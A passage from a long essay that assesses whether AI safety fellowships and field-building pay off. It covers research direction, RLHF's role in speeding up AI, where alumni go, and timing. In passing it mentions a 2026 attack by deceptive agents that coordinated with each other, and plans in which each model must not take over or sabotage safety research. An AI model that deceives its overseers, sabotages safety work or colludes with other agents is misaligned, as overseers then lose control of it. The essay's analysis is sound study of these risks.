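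We have better evidence about Carol's excuse that easy work leads to hard work. Several researchers justified reinforcement learning from human feedback as a first step towards scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that the next step more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on the subject at OpenAI, and says neither got very far. Ngo writes as a critic, but others can check his account by looking for the promised follow-up research.

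### Whether solving visible problems leaves the hidden ones

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. He argues that these people, who decide when to release a model, are unlikely to release one while a legible problem remains unsolved, so solving the problem mainly brings the release forward. That leaves less time to work on illegible problems, which don't delay a release. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have no value or do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

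Dai's example of a legible problem is a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon when asked. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists illegible ones, which are harder to grasp. They include the concentration of power in an economy run by AI, and the danger that AI systems will be bad at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research. One reader suspected that many such problems are neglected for good reason, and thought most of them could wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction, which could then help. Dai had already objected that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the AI.

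The argument depends on whether companies would wait to release a model until its legible problems are solved. Suppose that releasing a model with one such problem unsolved would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time. If the company would have released it anyway, solving the problem removes those ten percentage points of risk. If the company would have waited, solving the problem brings the release forward by a year, and losing that year adds, say, two points of risk from hidden problems. Solving the problem then does net harm only if the company was more than 83% likely to wait (10 divided by 12).

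Companies do not wait as reliably as Dai's argument assumes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as Dai would predict, but it had released the previous model, with added protections, despite the "Critical" rating. One commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot called itself MechaHitler. So Dai's argument is weakest where companies release a model despite noticing a problem, and strongest for problems that stop a sale, such as an agent's failure to follow instructions, which companies will spend their own money on anyway.

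Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, has given a different answer. By Dai's summary, he argues that researchers may need to solve a legible problem before they can solve a less legible one. For example, they may need to learn to align present models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai asks in return whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. A commenter found a compromise in a 2023 talk in which, as the commenter understood it, Shlegeris recommended working on problems that the labs do not see yet but will see by the time they build transformative AI. A fellowship could apply that rule by asking each applicant why no lab is already working on the project, and when one would start.

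### Whether any research can succeed before the danger arrives

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, holds that no research programme will succeed in time, so people should work to stop AI development. Its view carries weight because it has tried to solve the problem through research. MIRI promoted agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agents are, and for years it planned to build a safe superintelligence itself with a small team, according to a commenter on an earlier post in Ngo's *What just happened?* series. The commenter also recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, saying in an interview that he had done his crying in 2015.

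MIRI's conclusion holds only if superintelligence is closer than a solution to alignment, nobody will get a second chance after building a misaligned one, and stopping is feasible. The premise about second chances has become less secure. Yudkowsky expected AI to become superintelligent very quickly, while Christiano expected a gradual rise, and Ngo thinks events have proved Christiano right. A gradual rise produces failures that people can survive and study, such as the July attack. But the first system capable of taking over may still fail in ways that its weaker predecessors did not.

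MIRI's failure is limited evidence about everyone else's prospects. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* regretted that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people decided that all similar work was doomed. He considers the broad aims of such work essential to any serious approach. Dai instead criticizes MIRI's case for stopping, which he thinks relies too heavily on the danger that a misaligned AI will take over. If somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, he argues, the public would see no further reason to wait, even though other dangers remained.

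If MIRI is right, r is close to zero for most technical research, however well it is done. A fellowship's value would then come mainly from graduates who went on to work on stopping or slowing AI, and a donor might prefer to fund that work directly.

### The case for working on present models

People who do empirical work on present models can argue for it as well as answer objections. The older essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, so progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come the same way.

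The head of Anthropic's scalable-oversight team, replying to Ngo, set out a plan that many empirical researchers share. Developers build a series of AI systems, each of which must fail to take over, must not sabotage safety research, and must be useful enough to help make its successor safe. Small improvements matter a great deal, because a slightly more honest model gives slightly more reliable help with the next one. He also thinks the present situation could easily be worse, since today's models mostly refrain from the damage they could do, reason in text that people can read, and are somewhat useful for tasks that no program can score automatically.

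He defended simple methods on scientific grounds too. If debate appears to work, researchers need to know whether ordinary human feedback would have worked equally well, and they can't find out if they skip the simpler method. He also distrusted progress that people can recognise only through experts' arguments, since it leaves a field open to intellectual fashions.

Ngo replied that much of what went well was luck. His more serious objection is that developers have no reliable signal of how close they are to a takeover, so the plan will seem to work until it fails. Small risks also compound over successive generations. If each new generation has a 98% chance of being safe, the chance that ten in a row are safe is 82%; at 95%, it falls to 60%. Ngo compares the developers to a British governor of India, who kept control only while the people he governed were divided. By the time he made this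 comparison, the agents behind the July attack had already found a way to talk to each other.

The two men also disagree about what makes good science. Ngo favours work that tries to understand a surprising phenomenon, whether or not it has an immediate use, and he has come to think agent foundations is doing very well. He concedes that his reasons are hard to convey, so a donor without the relevant training has to take them on trust. This is a real disadvantage compared with experimental work, which others can repeat.

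An estimate of r for empirical research depends mostly on how hard the problem turns out to be. Here are two invented sets of beliefs:

| How hard alignment proves to be | Value of empirical work | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods like today's are enough, if labs apply them with care | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| They are enough to make AI systems that can safely help with the rest | 0.5 | 50% | 15% |
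| They fail, and only new theory or a halt would help | 0 | 20% | 80% |

The optimist's r, 0.55, is a little over four times the pessimist's, which is about 0.13. The two guesses for s, four useful projects in 100 and one in 1,000, differ by a factor of 40. Unless a donor is nearly certain that MIRI is right, or agrees with Dai that the work does harm, the direction of the research may matter less to a programme's value than the neglected question of whether anyone uses the results.

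### How the purpose of interpretability changed

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, shows how a large group of researchers can keep studying the same subject while the purpose of the research changes. Its main goal was to reverse-engineer neural networks so that people could understand the computations behind an answer. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described this as probably the field's most widely respected direction.

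In 2022, Neel Nanda published a long list of ways in which interpretability research might reduce the risk from AI. The most ambitious was to inspect a model and find out whether it was deceiving its makers. Less direct ways included helping people give better feedback, giving regulators something to require, and changing the culture of machine learning. The length of the list strengthened the case for the research, since it could help in many ways. It also made the case hard to refute, because anyone who lost confidence in one benefit could move to another.

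Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who trains newcomers to the field, went through the proposed benefits of interpretability research in 2023 and rejected nearly all of them. He thought using it to detect deception was out of reach and simpler methods would often do the same job. He also thought too large a share of junior researchers had gone into interpretability, which is a criticism of field-building as well as of the science.

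Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, later moved partway towards the critics' position. In 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into understandable parts, did worse than much simpler methods at the practical task of detecting harmful requests. By the end of that year the team had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now aims for partial understanding that helps with particular safety problems, and checks its progress on measurable tasks.

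Opinions still differ on what was lost. The head of scalable oversight at Anthropic says that many interpretability researchers consider their field unhealthy and full of illusory progress, and he recommends practical applications as the cure. Ngo admires the early work on how small circuits inside a network operate, but not the work on sparse autoencoders or the typical interpretability paper. Wentworth could describe the turn to practical tasks as another case of researchers choosing easy problems over important ones. But researchers also made that turn in response to an experiment that went against a favoured method, as one would hope in a healthy science.

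The drawback for field-builders is that programmes trained many people for the original purpose. Their skills carry over to the new one, but anyone who estimated r in 2022 based on the hope of reading a model's intentions would have put it too high. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Nanda has since said that most attempts to found new interpretability organisations seem doomed to him.

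### Who sets the direction

No one is in charge of the field, but money, jobs and supervision all influence what newcomers work on. Many training organisations depend on Coefficient's small capacity-building team, so a mistaken view held by a few grantmakers can spread through programmes that look independent.

Choosing unfashionable research can make it hard for a group to keep going, as one in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems found. One of its members recalled, in reply to Ngo, that in early 2023 the group had seen promising ways to make language models more capable. It worked instead on the theory of agents composed of other agents, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. Another commenter found records of about $2 million in grants to the group, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and only more recently from Coefficient, so a second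 funder with different tastes was enough to sustain it. The account of the group's difficulties is its own, and it may also have struggled for ordinary reasons.

Labs influence the direction of research through the jobs they offer. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI and hears from two safety thinkers. One of them has a theory that is compatible with racing, so it becomes company policy, and the company hires people to work on it. The story is invented, though its characters share first names with real people. The incentive it describes does not require anyone to be dishonest. By Kidd's figures, 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Habryka thinks programmes get the most applicants for whatever leads to highly paid industry jobs, and end up selecting for it.

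Mentors largely decide what gets researched, since a fellow usually works on a mentor's agenda. One critic accused MATS of replacing mentors who worked on the real problems with mentors who worked on easy and useless ones. Kidd replied that the critic meant two people, and that he thought both did important research. He said a committee of experts had advised on the decision, and that one of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a junior researcher. The critic, who also called MATS the best-run organisation he had come across, still thought deferring to a committee was no excuse. A committee of established researchers will tend to approve what established researchers already do, even when every member is fair.

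Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors made a broader criticism in the journal First Monday in 2024. They examined four settings in which the community forms its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, as people with shared moral convictions recruit newcomers, teach them what counts as an important question, pay for the answers and judge them, often with money from the same few donors. A study of this kind can show how a closed community would work, but not how often it shuts out good ideas from outside or that its beliefs are false.

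One answer to the charge that the field has a closed culture is that it publishes its own harshest critics. LessWrong readers gave 328 points to Wentworth's post, which dismisses most of the field's research, and the forum's editors featured Dai's. But both men share the community's basic assumptions about AI, so their popularity is little evidence of how it would treat a critic who rejected those assumptions. Applauding critics also takes less commitment than employing them, so a better test of openness would be the share of grants and fellowship places that go to people who think the main agendas are wrong.

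### Whether more people would correct a wrong direction

Kidd responded to the worry that the field lacks good ideas by arguing that most clever people are outside it, so reaching more of them should produce new research agendas. He would also like more prizes for ideas and more programmes that help people develop their own agendas.

The invented cohort of 100 shows when he would be right. If 1,000 people joined and still divided equally between hard and tractable problems, after two years 20 would remain on the hard ones, instead of two. That could be decisive if one of the 20 solved something. But the people who stay become the next mentors. If the next 100 newcomers divide in the same proportions as those who stayed, only about six start on the hard problems, and after two years probably none of them is left. So growth helps if newcomers choose their problems independently, but it makes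 the imbalance permanent if they choose from what their seniors work on.

The spread of control research suggests that many researchers copy other people's agendas. A commenter on *What just happened?* thought that Redwood had taken up control for reasons specific to its position and moment, that its junior imitators did not fully understand those reasons, and that many of them largely wasted their time. He blamed the structure of small grants and training programmes, which made people start building on the third day. He thought they should instead spend six weeks reading and writing about why the work mattered, then two more drafting experiments that a lab could run. He suspected that mentors would have welcomed this, but that the juniors never asked.

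Interpretability is a more encouraging case. DeepMind's researchers could change course after bad results because they had permanent jobs, and nobody was going to judge them on a single project. A fellow who has three months and must also apply for further funding has a strong incentive to finish the original project. To get corrections from newcomers, a programme would have to pay some of them for long enough to try a hard problem and fail, and treat a clear explanation of why an approach does not work as a success. Funders could let selectors who disagree with the main committees allocate part of their money. They could also ask every large research programme to state in advance which findings would make it change direction, as Ngo asks of individuals.

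## Subtracting the speed-up of AI that the field may cause

A programme can change careers, find its graduates jobs and produce research that labs use, and still raise the risk if it brings powerful AI closer. The formula subtracts this harm, h, from the value of each participant. The field can speed up AI in three ways. People trained for safety may go into capabilities research. Safety research may make AI more useful, which attracts money to build more of it. The field may also help to found, fund or lend credibility to the frontier labs. A fellowship starting this year mainly risks sending people into capabilities research. The evidence on the other two mechanisms is mostly historical, but critics think it predicts what the field will do next.

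### Where the alumni go

In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied in time, 78% said they were doing alignment or control research, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4%) said they were working on AI capabilities. Two others gave the same answer later in the year, and including them would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS left them out because several other alumni had also replied late. More than half of the alumni did not reply in time, and those who had moved to capabilities research may have been less keen to say so.

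The alumni classified their own jobs, and those on safety teams at the labs generally chose alignment and control. MATS later gave a less favourable ratio, about eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, without saying who classified the jobs. If Kidd's figure of 80% in safety work describes the same people, about 10% are in capabilities research. That would be about six people from a cohort of 63, the size of the winter 2023–24 programme. In 2023, MATS had thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers.

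The difference may come from better records, more hiring by the labs, or alumni who began in safety and later moved. If many moved, a survey taken a year after a fellowship will make the fellowship look safer than it is. Clay made another rough estimate from profiles of alumni of nine fellowships. He counted about 30 people, or 4.5%, at frontier labs outside the explicit safety teams, though he judged the jobs quickly and by eye.

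A job title also doesn't settle whether someone's work is safety or capabilities research. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that some alignment work should count as capabilities research because it makes today's models just reliable enough to deploy but doesn't help control much stronger ones. If half of the 22% of MATS alumni who do safety work at for-profit companies were counted as doing capabilities research instead, the ratio would fall from eight to one to a little over three to one.

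None of these ratios measures what the programmes changed. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. It paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants to engage with hard questions about safety, to put off people who only wanted a start in the industry. If most scholars were already heading for the AI industry, MATS is not to blame for those who ended up there, and each one it diverted to safety adds a worker to safety research and removes one from capabilities research.

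But over a third of those who answered a later cohort's survey said that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research that winter. If one of them gains skills and contacts at MATS and then takes a capabilities job, safety loses a researcher to capabilities research. A low stipend doesn't prevent this, because it can only deter people from joining the fellowship. Nobody has published a count of switches in either direction.

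### When a better ratio lowers the risk

Defenders of the programmes often answer that safety is so neglected that a programme can help even if some of its graduates go into capabilities research. To illustrate this, a commenter on Bergal's post imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers, 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 people to each group. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, so capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by seven to one instead of ten to one. The commenter thought that a programme that lost half its graduates to capabilities research would be far worse than MATS.

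Whether seven to one is safer than ten to one depends on what safety needs. Suppose that dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and that everyone contributes equally:

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Years until dangerous AI | 10 | 9.5 |
| Researcher-years of safety work by then | 10,000 | about 14,300 |

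The programme brings the danger forward by almost six months, but the field gets 43% more work done before the danger arrives. If the risk depends on the total amount of safety work done by then, the programme reduces the risk.

Some kinds of safety work take time however many people do them. A treaty needs years of negotiation, a court case has to go through its stages, and a researcher may have to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. If safety depends on work like this, the extra 500 researchers can't make up for the lost half-year, and the programme does harm despite the better ratio. MATS said that since summer 2022 it had been trying to get as much research done in parallel as was prudent, and that slower, serial work would be wiser if there were more time. The ratio argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects powerful AI soon and believes that more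 researchers can still solve the problem, and much weaker for someone who thinks the world mainly needs time to agree on rules.

Even where the ratio is what matters, the argument can justify too much. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one, a programme improves the ratio as long as it sends more than one person into safety for every ten it sends into capabilities. The older essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the imbalance at about 300 to one, counting everyone in machine learning. By that count, a programme could lose almost 300 graduates to capabilities for every one it kept in safety and still claim to have helped. The arithmetic is correct for average researchers, because 300 more people hardly speed up a field of 100,000. It fails if the people a safety programme selects are much better than average, or if they go to the few companies that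 determine how fast the field advances.

In 2023, MATS estimated that one more median scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, reasoning that most capabilities researchers did nothing important and that safety had easier problems left to solve. A later comment from MATS raised the figure to about 100, while allowing that ten was not crazy. Neither estimate came with a calculation. Both also compare medians, which are a poor guide to the danger if a few unusual people do most of the accelerating, as the history of ChatGPT suggests they can.

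### How a safety technique became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main example of safety research that sped up AI. In its usual form it has five steps:

1. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer a question.
2. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
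3. The model produces several answers to each of many new questions, and people rank them.
4. A second model learns from these rankings to predict which answers people will prefer.
5. Further training adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

The technique appealed to safety researchers because people often can't state precisely what they want but can recognize it when they see it. It offered a way to avoid the badly specified goals that worried Karnofsky. It also made a model far more pleasant to use.

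*What just happened?*, Ngo's history of the period, follows the technique from agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed instructions. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, three of the researchers behind this work, saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight. A parallel project, WebGPT, trained a model to browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers the project's leader, John Schulman, arguing roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, though a colleague on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling them at the time that this was a poor reason to join.

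ChatGPT combined the two lines of work. Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code and used ideas from InstructGPT. Someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

In 2023, Christiano defended his part. In the passages that Ngo quotes, he argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had stopped after the second step and trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, its contribution can hardly have been minor.

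The comparison contradicts Christiano only if the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes it just as a "175B GPT-3 model". Ngo adds in brackets that it had been fine-tuned this way, which he takes from a chart in the paper. If it had not, the result shows that some form of fine-tuning was very valuable, but Christiano could still be right that imitation would have been enough.

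Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, raised the separate problem that the small model had trained on the preferences of the people who judged it, so it had probably learned their particular tastes. Ngo first said this did not change his point much, but when a reader pressed him he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He also cites the early Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which he says had no training from human feedback and produced unhinged replies. But Sydney is a single product and may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Human feedback probably made ChatGPT better, but the available comparisons do not show how much less successful the product would have been without it.

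Someone else might have built a similar chatbot soon afterwards. Ngo answers that the most likely candidates were also safety researchers. After leaving OpenAI for DeepMind, Irving started work on DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected the method to fail. In its first paper, Anthropic presented a general assistant, the forerunner of its Claude models, as a way to study alignment. Each group could truthfully say that another would have done the work anyway, but if all three had held back, the delay might have been considerable.

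Judging each group separately can hide their combined effect, as with the five influences on Kidd's career, and here that effect would be harmful. A funder who supports many people with similar beliefs therefore needs to ask what happens if they all reason alike.

Some people did hold back. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out. He also accused Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, of being unwilling to delay a paper showing how predictably models improve with size. He withdrew the charge after readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. These cases show that restraint was possible, but also that one group's restraint achieves little when another group goes ahead.

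Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable-oversight team, accepts much of this history but not the conclusion. In his reply to *What just happened?*, he argues that progress on alignment will nearly always make AI easier to sell, because many of a product's most visible faults are alignment faults. Showing that a technique sped up AI is therefore not enough to condemn it, since its benefits might outweigh the harm. He thinks Ngo assumes, without arguing for it, that the benefits are close to zero.

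Marks is right that the benefits need counting, but the field's defenders can't claim credit for them without also accepting some blame for the speed-up. The field deserves little of either if companies would have fixed these faults anyway for commercial reasons, and a share of both if it brought the fixes forward. For example, someone who says the labs adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback because of safety researchers can't also say that ChatGPT would have arrived just as soon without them.

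A fair judgement also depends on what people could have known. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the labs, had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text because its researchers expected the method to fail when pushed too hard and measured how it failed. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. This matters less for the estimate of h than for anyone's reputation, because a reasonable bet that went wrong still counts as harm, and it suggests that today's reasonable bets can go wrong too.

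### Whether starting early prevents a sudden jump

Christiano also argued that some acceleration is useful. If people hold back on one ingredient of AI while the others keep improving, an "overhang" builds up, and progress is sudden when somebody stops holding back. He preferred that the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because spending would have further to rise afterwards if it cost only $1 billion.

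Without early research, AI might take nine years to become nearly dangerous and then, with cheap chips everywhere, only one more year to become dangerous. With early research, it might become nearly dangerous after six years and stay there for two, because chips would be scarcer. Early research would then shorten the total time by two years but double the time people have to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. That trade is worth making if one extra year at the late stage does more good than the three years lost at the early one.

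This is a serious argument, and the events of summer 2026 support part of it. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned things about deceptive agents that they could not have learned from the models of 2019, and the attack made it politically possible to discuss a slowdown. A year with nearly dangerous systems may well be as useful as several years without them.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that early research does not affect the supply of chips. AI investment made up 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025, according to a figure Ngo cites. If ChatGPT's success caused chip factories and data centres to be built sooner, early research did not leave chips scarce at the end. In the example, AI would then become nearly dangerous after six years and dangerous a year later, so three years would be lost with nothing gained in return.

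Ngo also thinks people used the argument too freely. Anyone who wanted to speed up one ingredient of AI could assume that another would limit progress later, and collectively people found reasons to speed up nearly every ingredient. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that overhang.

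Many people in the field now expect AI systems to improve their own software rapidly without waiting for more chips. Ngo thinks this defeats the overhang argument, because the supply of hardware would no longer limit progress. One reader disagreed, pointing out that even a software-driven takeoff goes more slowly on fewer chips, so an early start is better. Another answered that self-improvement now looks likely to begin in the next two or three years, during the steepest growth in hardware investment, which would make this almost the worst time to try to use up the overhang.

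The overhang argument has lost some supporters. Marks finds most of Christiano's defence solid in retrospect but calls the arguments about overhang bad or half-baked. A reader who once found them extremely convincing now doubts that AI would have moved much faster afterwards if the boom in language models had come four years later. The arguments are right that a late year can be worth more than an early one. But using them to justify speeding up AI today would require evidence that the chip supply will not respond, and recent experience suggests that it will.

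### When a safety score measures general ability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, tried to test directly whether safety work is separate from capabilities work by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general ability. If the most capable models nearly always get the best safety scores, the benchmark is probably measuring general ability. According to one of the researchers, in a reply to *What just happened?*, about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with general ability, including those that measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. The researchers recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report this correlation instead of relying on verbal arguments that it measures safety.

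A high correlation may mean that a researcher who improves the score is also making the model more capable, which adds to h. Or it may mean that the score would have risen anyway as models grew, which makes the research redundant but harmless. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which is true, because it compares finished models and does not show what happens when somebody works on the benchmark. Even if the correlation is low, the research could still speed up AI. For example, a method could reduce a specific danger without raising any general score, and so remove the last obstacle to a product's release.

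The study is also two years old, so it covers none of the models that matter now. A reader asked its author for results on the models of 2025 and 2026 and got no answer in the discussion. Updating the study would be an inexpensive fellowship project, and a funder could require applicants whose work depends on a benchmark to supply the correlation for current models.

The overlap between safety and capabilities research has moved to new areas. Ngo expects the next to be scalable oversight. A method that lets people grade work they can't easily check could supply training data for the next model long before the method can reliably supervise a much stronger one. He has the same worry about efforts to automate alignment research, because a model that gets better at designing safety experiments will probably get better at designing other machine-learning experiments too. The former colleague who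 objected to WebGPT wishes that people working on safety would stop making models better at conceptual research.

Marks gives some evidence against his own side when he says that he now publishes less of his work than before. Some of it is too routine, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. But some would also make models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. If a safety team's results are worth keeping from rivals, its company would want at least some of that work for reasons other than safety. The work may still be good for safety, but a donor should not have to pay for it.

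### The field's part in founding the labs

The field has had links to the three leading labs since the labs began. Shane Legg was an early participant in LessWrong and gave talks about the danger of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, invested early in DeepMind. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, left to start Anthropic with several colleagues. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested in that round.

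These facts show that the field was involved, but not that the labs would have failed without it. Thirty million dollars is very little compared with what technology companies later invested in OpenAI. But the help may have mattered more for its timing or the people it attracted, because an investor who commits before others will, or a safety team that persuades a talented researcher to join, can matter more than a much larger investment five years later.

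The field also improved the labs' reputations. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, described how the company prepared researchers for questions about existential risk. They were to call the fear science fiction, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because a team of experts was working on that, and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of internal argument. The company therefore benefited from the reassurance its safety team provided while the team's own members could not easily speak about the danger. The former employee says that this improved as concern about AI became respectable.

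Money from people close to the field still goes into AI. Ngo points to Situational Awareness, an investment fund founded by a former member of OpenAI's alignment staff, with a former MIRI employee as research director. He says it recently put $400 million into breaking a bottleneck in chip production. A reader objected that the fund is not a fair example of AI safety, because its founder openly wants America to build superintelligence quickly. The reader is right that most people in the field would not endorse the investment. But field-builders still have to include alumni who speed up AI when they estimate the field's effect.

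A commenter on Bergal's post wrote that capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as one of its results, though he was not certain that it should.

Habryka and Bergal both replied that anyone who blames the field for the labs must also credit it with the rest of the movement. For Habryka, that includes a public record of having worried about the problem for a long time and for unselfish reasons, and a body of ideas that people across the world now use when they try to understand AI. He thinks this may outweigh the harm from acceleration, but he also finds it quite plausible that the field's overall effect is negative. Bergal is more confident that the effect is positive. She doubts that AI would have developed much more slowly without the field, and expects that people would have faced the same dangers with less understanding.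 She adds that so much money and talent now flow into AI for other reasons that new programmes can accelerate it far less than the early field did.

Their accounting rule is fair. One of Ngo's readers pointed out the opposite error when he accused people who defend speeding everything up of treating their good effects as counterfactual and their bad effects as inevitable. But we can't get the total from the rule alone, or learn from it whether the good and the harm had to come together. People could have written the books, run the courses and warned governments without investing in a lab. A donor deciding what to fund next can choose between those activities, so knowing which parts of the field did the damage is much more useful to her than knowing the field's total effect.

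Habryka's main complaint is about this choice. He believes that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. By his short test, a programme is likely to do harm if it mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and likely to do good if it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and to be accurate about it. He offered this as his best short summary, not as a complete rule.

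A funder can apply this test using facts that programmes could collect. A fellowship could report what share of its graduates work for employers who profit when models become more capable, and what share have a living that depends on being right about the risk. A course that prepares officials to question a lab's claims would do well on this test, while a bootcamp whose graduates mostly join the labs would do badly, even if they all had "safety" in their job titles. Marks, who works at a lab, partly agrees. He thinks accelerating a favoured company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and that joining METR, Redwood, a government institute or a lab's safety team is substantially better. He and Habryka therefore disagree about joining a lab's safety team, but not about joining the rest of the company.

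However, people don't always follow their incentives. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned, and became one of the best-known people warning about the company, partly because he had worked there. A strict version of Habryka's test would have kept him out. One reader of *What just happened?* was glad that he went but would tell the average MATS scholar not to follow him, for fear that the job would change the scholar's beliefs first. It seems sensible to use the test this way, as a presumption about programmes that place dozens of people, with exceptions for individuals who can say beforehand what would make them leave.

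### What no defender has put a number on

No one has established by how many months the field brought powerful AI forward. One of Ngo's readers, who thinks the harm is exaggerated, guessed at most 24 to 48 months but gave no calculation. Another pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on anyway. A third asked for an estimate of how much harm the acceleration had done, "using numbers instead of just vibes", but nobody had supplied one.

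The critics have not done this subtraction either. Ngo says he is not confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world, because he does not trust anyone, himself included, to work out such large alternative histories. He criticizes people in the field for reasoning badly about their own effects, and their colleagues for letting them. But defenders have more of a duty to estimate the speed-up, because they are asking people for money and careers, and because Bergal's claim that the acceleration was too small to matter much is itself a claim about its size.

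Suppose, using an invented figure, that the risk of catastrophe rises by two percentage points for each year sooner that powerful AI arrives. If the field brought powerful AI forward by one year, it must have lowered the risk by two points in other ways to break even. If it did so by four years, it must have lowered the risk by eight. For someone who believes that the field's research has changed little so far, that reduction would have to come from better public understanding and better-prepared governments.

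The numbers are much smaller for one new programme. A fellowship might have 100 graduates, ten of whom do capabilities research that they would not otherwise have done. In a profession of 10,000, ten average people speed up the work by about 0.1%. If dangerous AI is five years away, it arrives just under two days sooner, which adds about a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk. The fellowship's additional safety workers, perhaps five of them if c is 0.05, would have to lower the risk by more than that. This may be achievable, but one graduate who speeds up the whole profession by 1% would do ten times as much harm as the ten average ones combined.

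Programmes have most of what they need to improve on these guesses. Each year they could publish how many alumni do safety work, capabilities work or both. An outsider who doesn't know which programme the alumni attended could sort the jobs by their descriptions. Programmes could also ask new fellows what they would have done if rejected, as MATS did in 2023, and check five years later who had switched between safety and capabilities work. Funders could commission several people who disagree about the field to estimate when each lab would have had a product like ChatGPT if safety researchers had not been involved, and to publish their ranges with reasons. Coefficient, which inherited Open Philanthropy's part in this history, has the records and a particular obligation to pay for this work without controlling its conclusions.

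## Checking whether the people arrive in time

The remaining term in the formula is t, the share of a recruit's work that comes in time to matter. It depends on when powerful AI arrives, how long the recruit takes to become useful, and whether AI systems will soon do the same work.

### Why growth should come early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that work on a specific danger is usually worth more the closer the danger is. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety long before the danger arrives may have picked the wrong approach, or a problem that others might have solved anyway or that later tools might make easy. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it could plausibly make early research on a specific danger worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later.

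Growing a field is different, because recruits bring in further recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. People are also more adaptable than finished research, since they can change subject when priorities change. Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, attracts serious academics, or must be done in many successive stages.

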